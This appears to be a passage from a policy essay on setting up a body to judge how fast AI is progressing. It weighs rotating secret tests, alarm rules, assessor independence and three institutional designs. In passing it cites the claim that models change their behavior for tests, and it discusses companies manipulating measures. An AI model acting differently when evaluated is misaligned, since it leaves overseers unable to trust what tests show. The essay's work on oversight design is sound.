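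Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, built its AILuminate test with reserve sets of prompts for this purpose. Each replacement adds some error, because nobody can match the difficulty of two sets exactly. If the typical error is two points and the body replaces the questions every year, the total error after four replacements is typically about four points. That is small beside 60 points of normal progress, but a two-point error in a single quarter could look like a change of pace.

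Using several measures makes cheating harder because a company has to manipulate more of them, but the body then needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it has four measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and their errors are unrelated. If one alarm is enough to start an investigation, a company would have to manipulate all four measures to avoid one, but the chance of a false start is 19% a year. If two alarms are required, that chance falls to 1.4%, but the company would have to manipulate only three. The chance of a false start under the two-alarm rule would be higher than 1.4% if the measures shared a flaw.

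Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) proposes that governments oversee AI through inquiry, because benchmarks fail to capture how models change their behavior for the test. Investigators who can choose new questions as they go are harder to prepare for, but their findings are harder to compare from one year to the next, so a body that estimates a trend would still need some fixed tests. It could use secret, rotating tests for the long-run record and send in investigators whenever several measures disagreed.

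### Objections to having such a body

Some critics would say an official verdict gives weak science false authority. Their concern about the science is reasonable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, who says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A body can publish probabilities and ranges, but news reports tend to drop them, as they did with METR's doubts about bottlenecks. Still, a government without an official estimate uses a figure from a company or a think tank, which may have had less scrutiny.

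A verdict can also arrive too late to be useful. METR published its study of Anthropic one week after its investigators finished, which suggests that much of the delay in economics is a choice. A body could issue a provisional opinion within weeks of an alarm and a firmer one later, provided it labelled them clearly. It would be little help with decisions that cannot wait that long, such as whether to delay a model's release next week.

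Publishing the causes of fast progress may help competitors speed up, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible so that companies can learn from each other's safety work, outside scientists can form their own views, and everyone can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. But Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where companies gain from copying each other's precautions. A body judging pace could not publish as freely, and might have to give only an outline of what caused a speed-up.

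Competing assessors are useful when they get the same data and must all publish their results, and an official body could ensure both. They might work better than a single official assessor. OpenAI defends its choice of several organisations on these grounds, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its aim of "diverse expertise and approaches". However, its four assessors study different subjects on different terms, so they can't check each other's results. Competition could even mislead readers if companies choose which results to publish. Suppose three equally good assessors measure a true speed-up of 1.9, each with a typical error of 0.3. If the company publishes only the lowest figure, readers will see about 1.65 on average.

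Governments may also press the body for a particular finding. A government might want a finding of slow progress to justify having no rules, or one of fast progress to justify a larger budget for its security agencies. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, criticises the US framework for testing AI models for keeping the criteria, the companies and the "trusted partners" secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent or whether anyone has pressured them. Fixed publication dates and public methods would make interference easier to spot, though they could not prevent ministers from applying pressure in private.

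### Three designs compared

The table compares what three kinds of body could reasonably be expected to achieve: a government office, a non-profit that works under contracts with AI companies, and an international panel.

| Safeguard | Government office | Non-profit under contract | International panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Law can fix terms, but ministers may favour allies | Chooses its own staff, but companies can choose another assessor | Many countries share control, and may trade expertise for balance |
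| Funding | Public money, which a government can cut | Donations, often with free computing from companies | Contributions from several governments |
| Access | Legal powers, but only over companies in its jurisdiction | Potentially deep, but companies can end it | Mostly published research unless governments grant more |
| Redaction | Law can set the grounds and an appeal, but security agencies may demand secrecy | Depends on each contract | Little to redact without private data |
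| Fixed methods | Stable, but slow to change | Quick to change, so needs public commitments | Slow to agree on and to change |
| Revisions and dissents | Possible if the law protects them | Possible if the contracts allow them | Easy to publish, though members may seek consensus |
| Separation from decisions | Only if it stands apart from the regulator | Full, but nobody has to respond | Full, but nobody has to respond |

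A government office is the most likely to have lasting access, but it needs money and staff to use its legal powers. Taylor (2026), who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that its team lacked the funding and access to work inside the laboratories. The non-profit can start soonest, and METR has already produced a verdict of this kind, but a non-profit has limited capacity and relies on the laboratories' consent. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose staff rotate. An international panel would gain acceptance across borders most easily, but would have the most trouble getting access to companies.

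A country could also combine the designs by passing a law that requires AI companies to give an accredited non-profit access and pay a levy towards its costs. The companies could then no longer end that access or choose the assessor, but whoever accredited the non-profit would gain some of that power.
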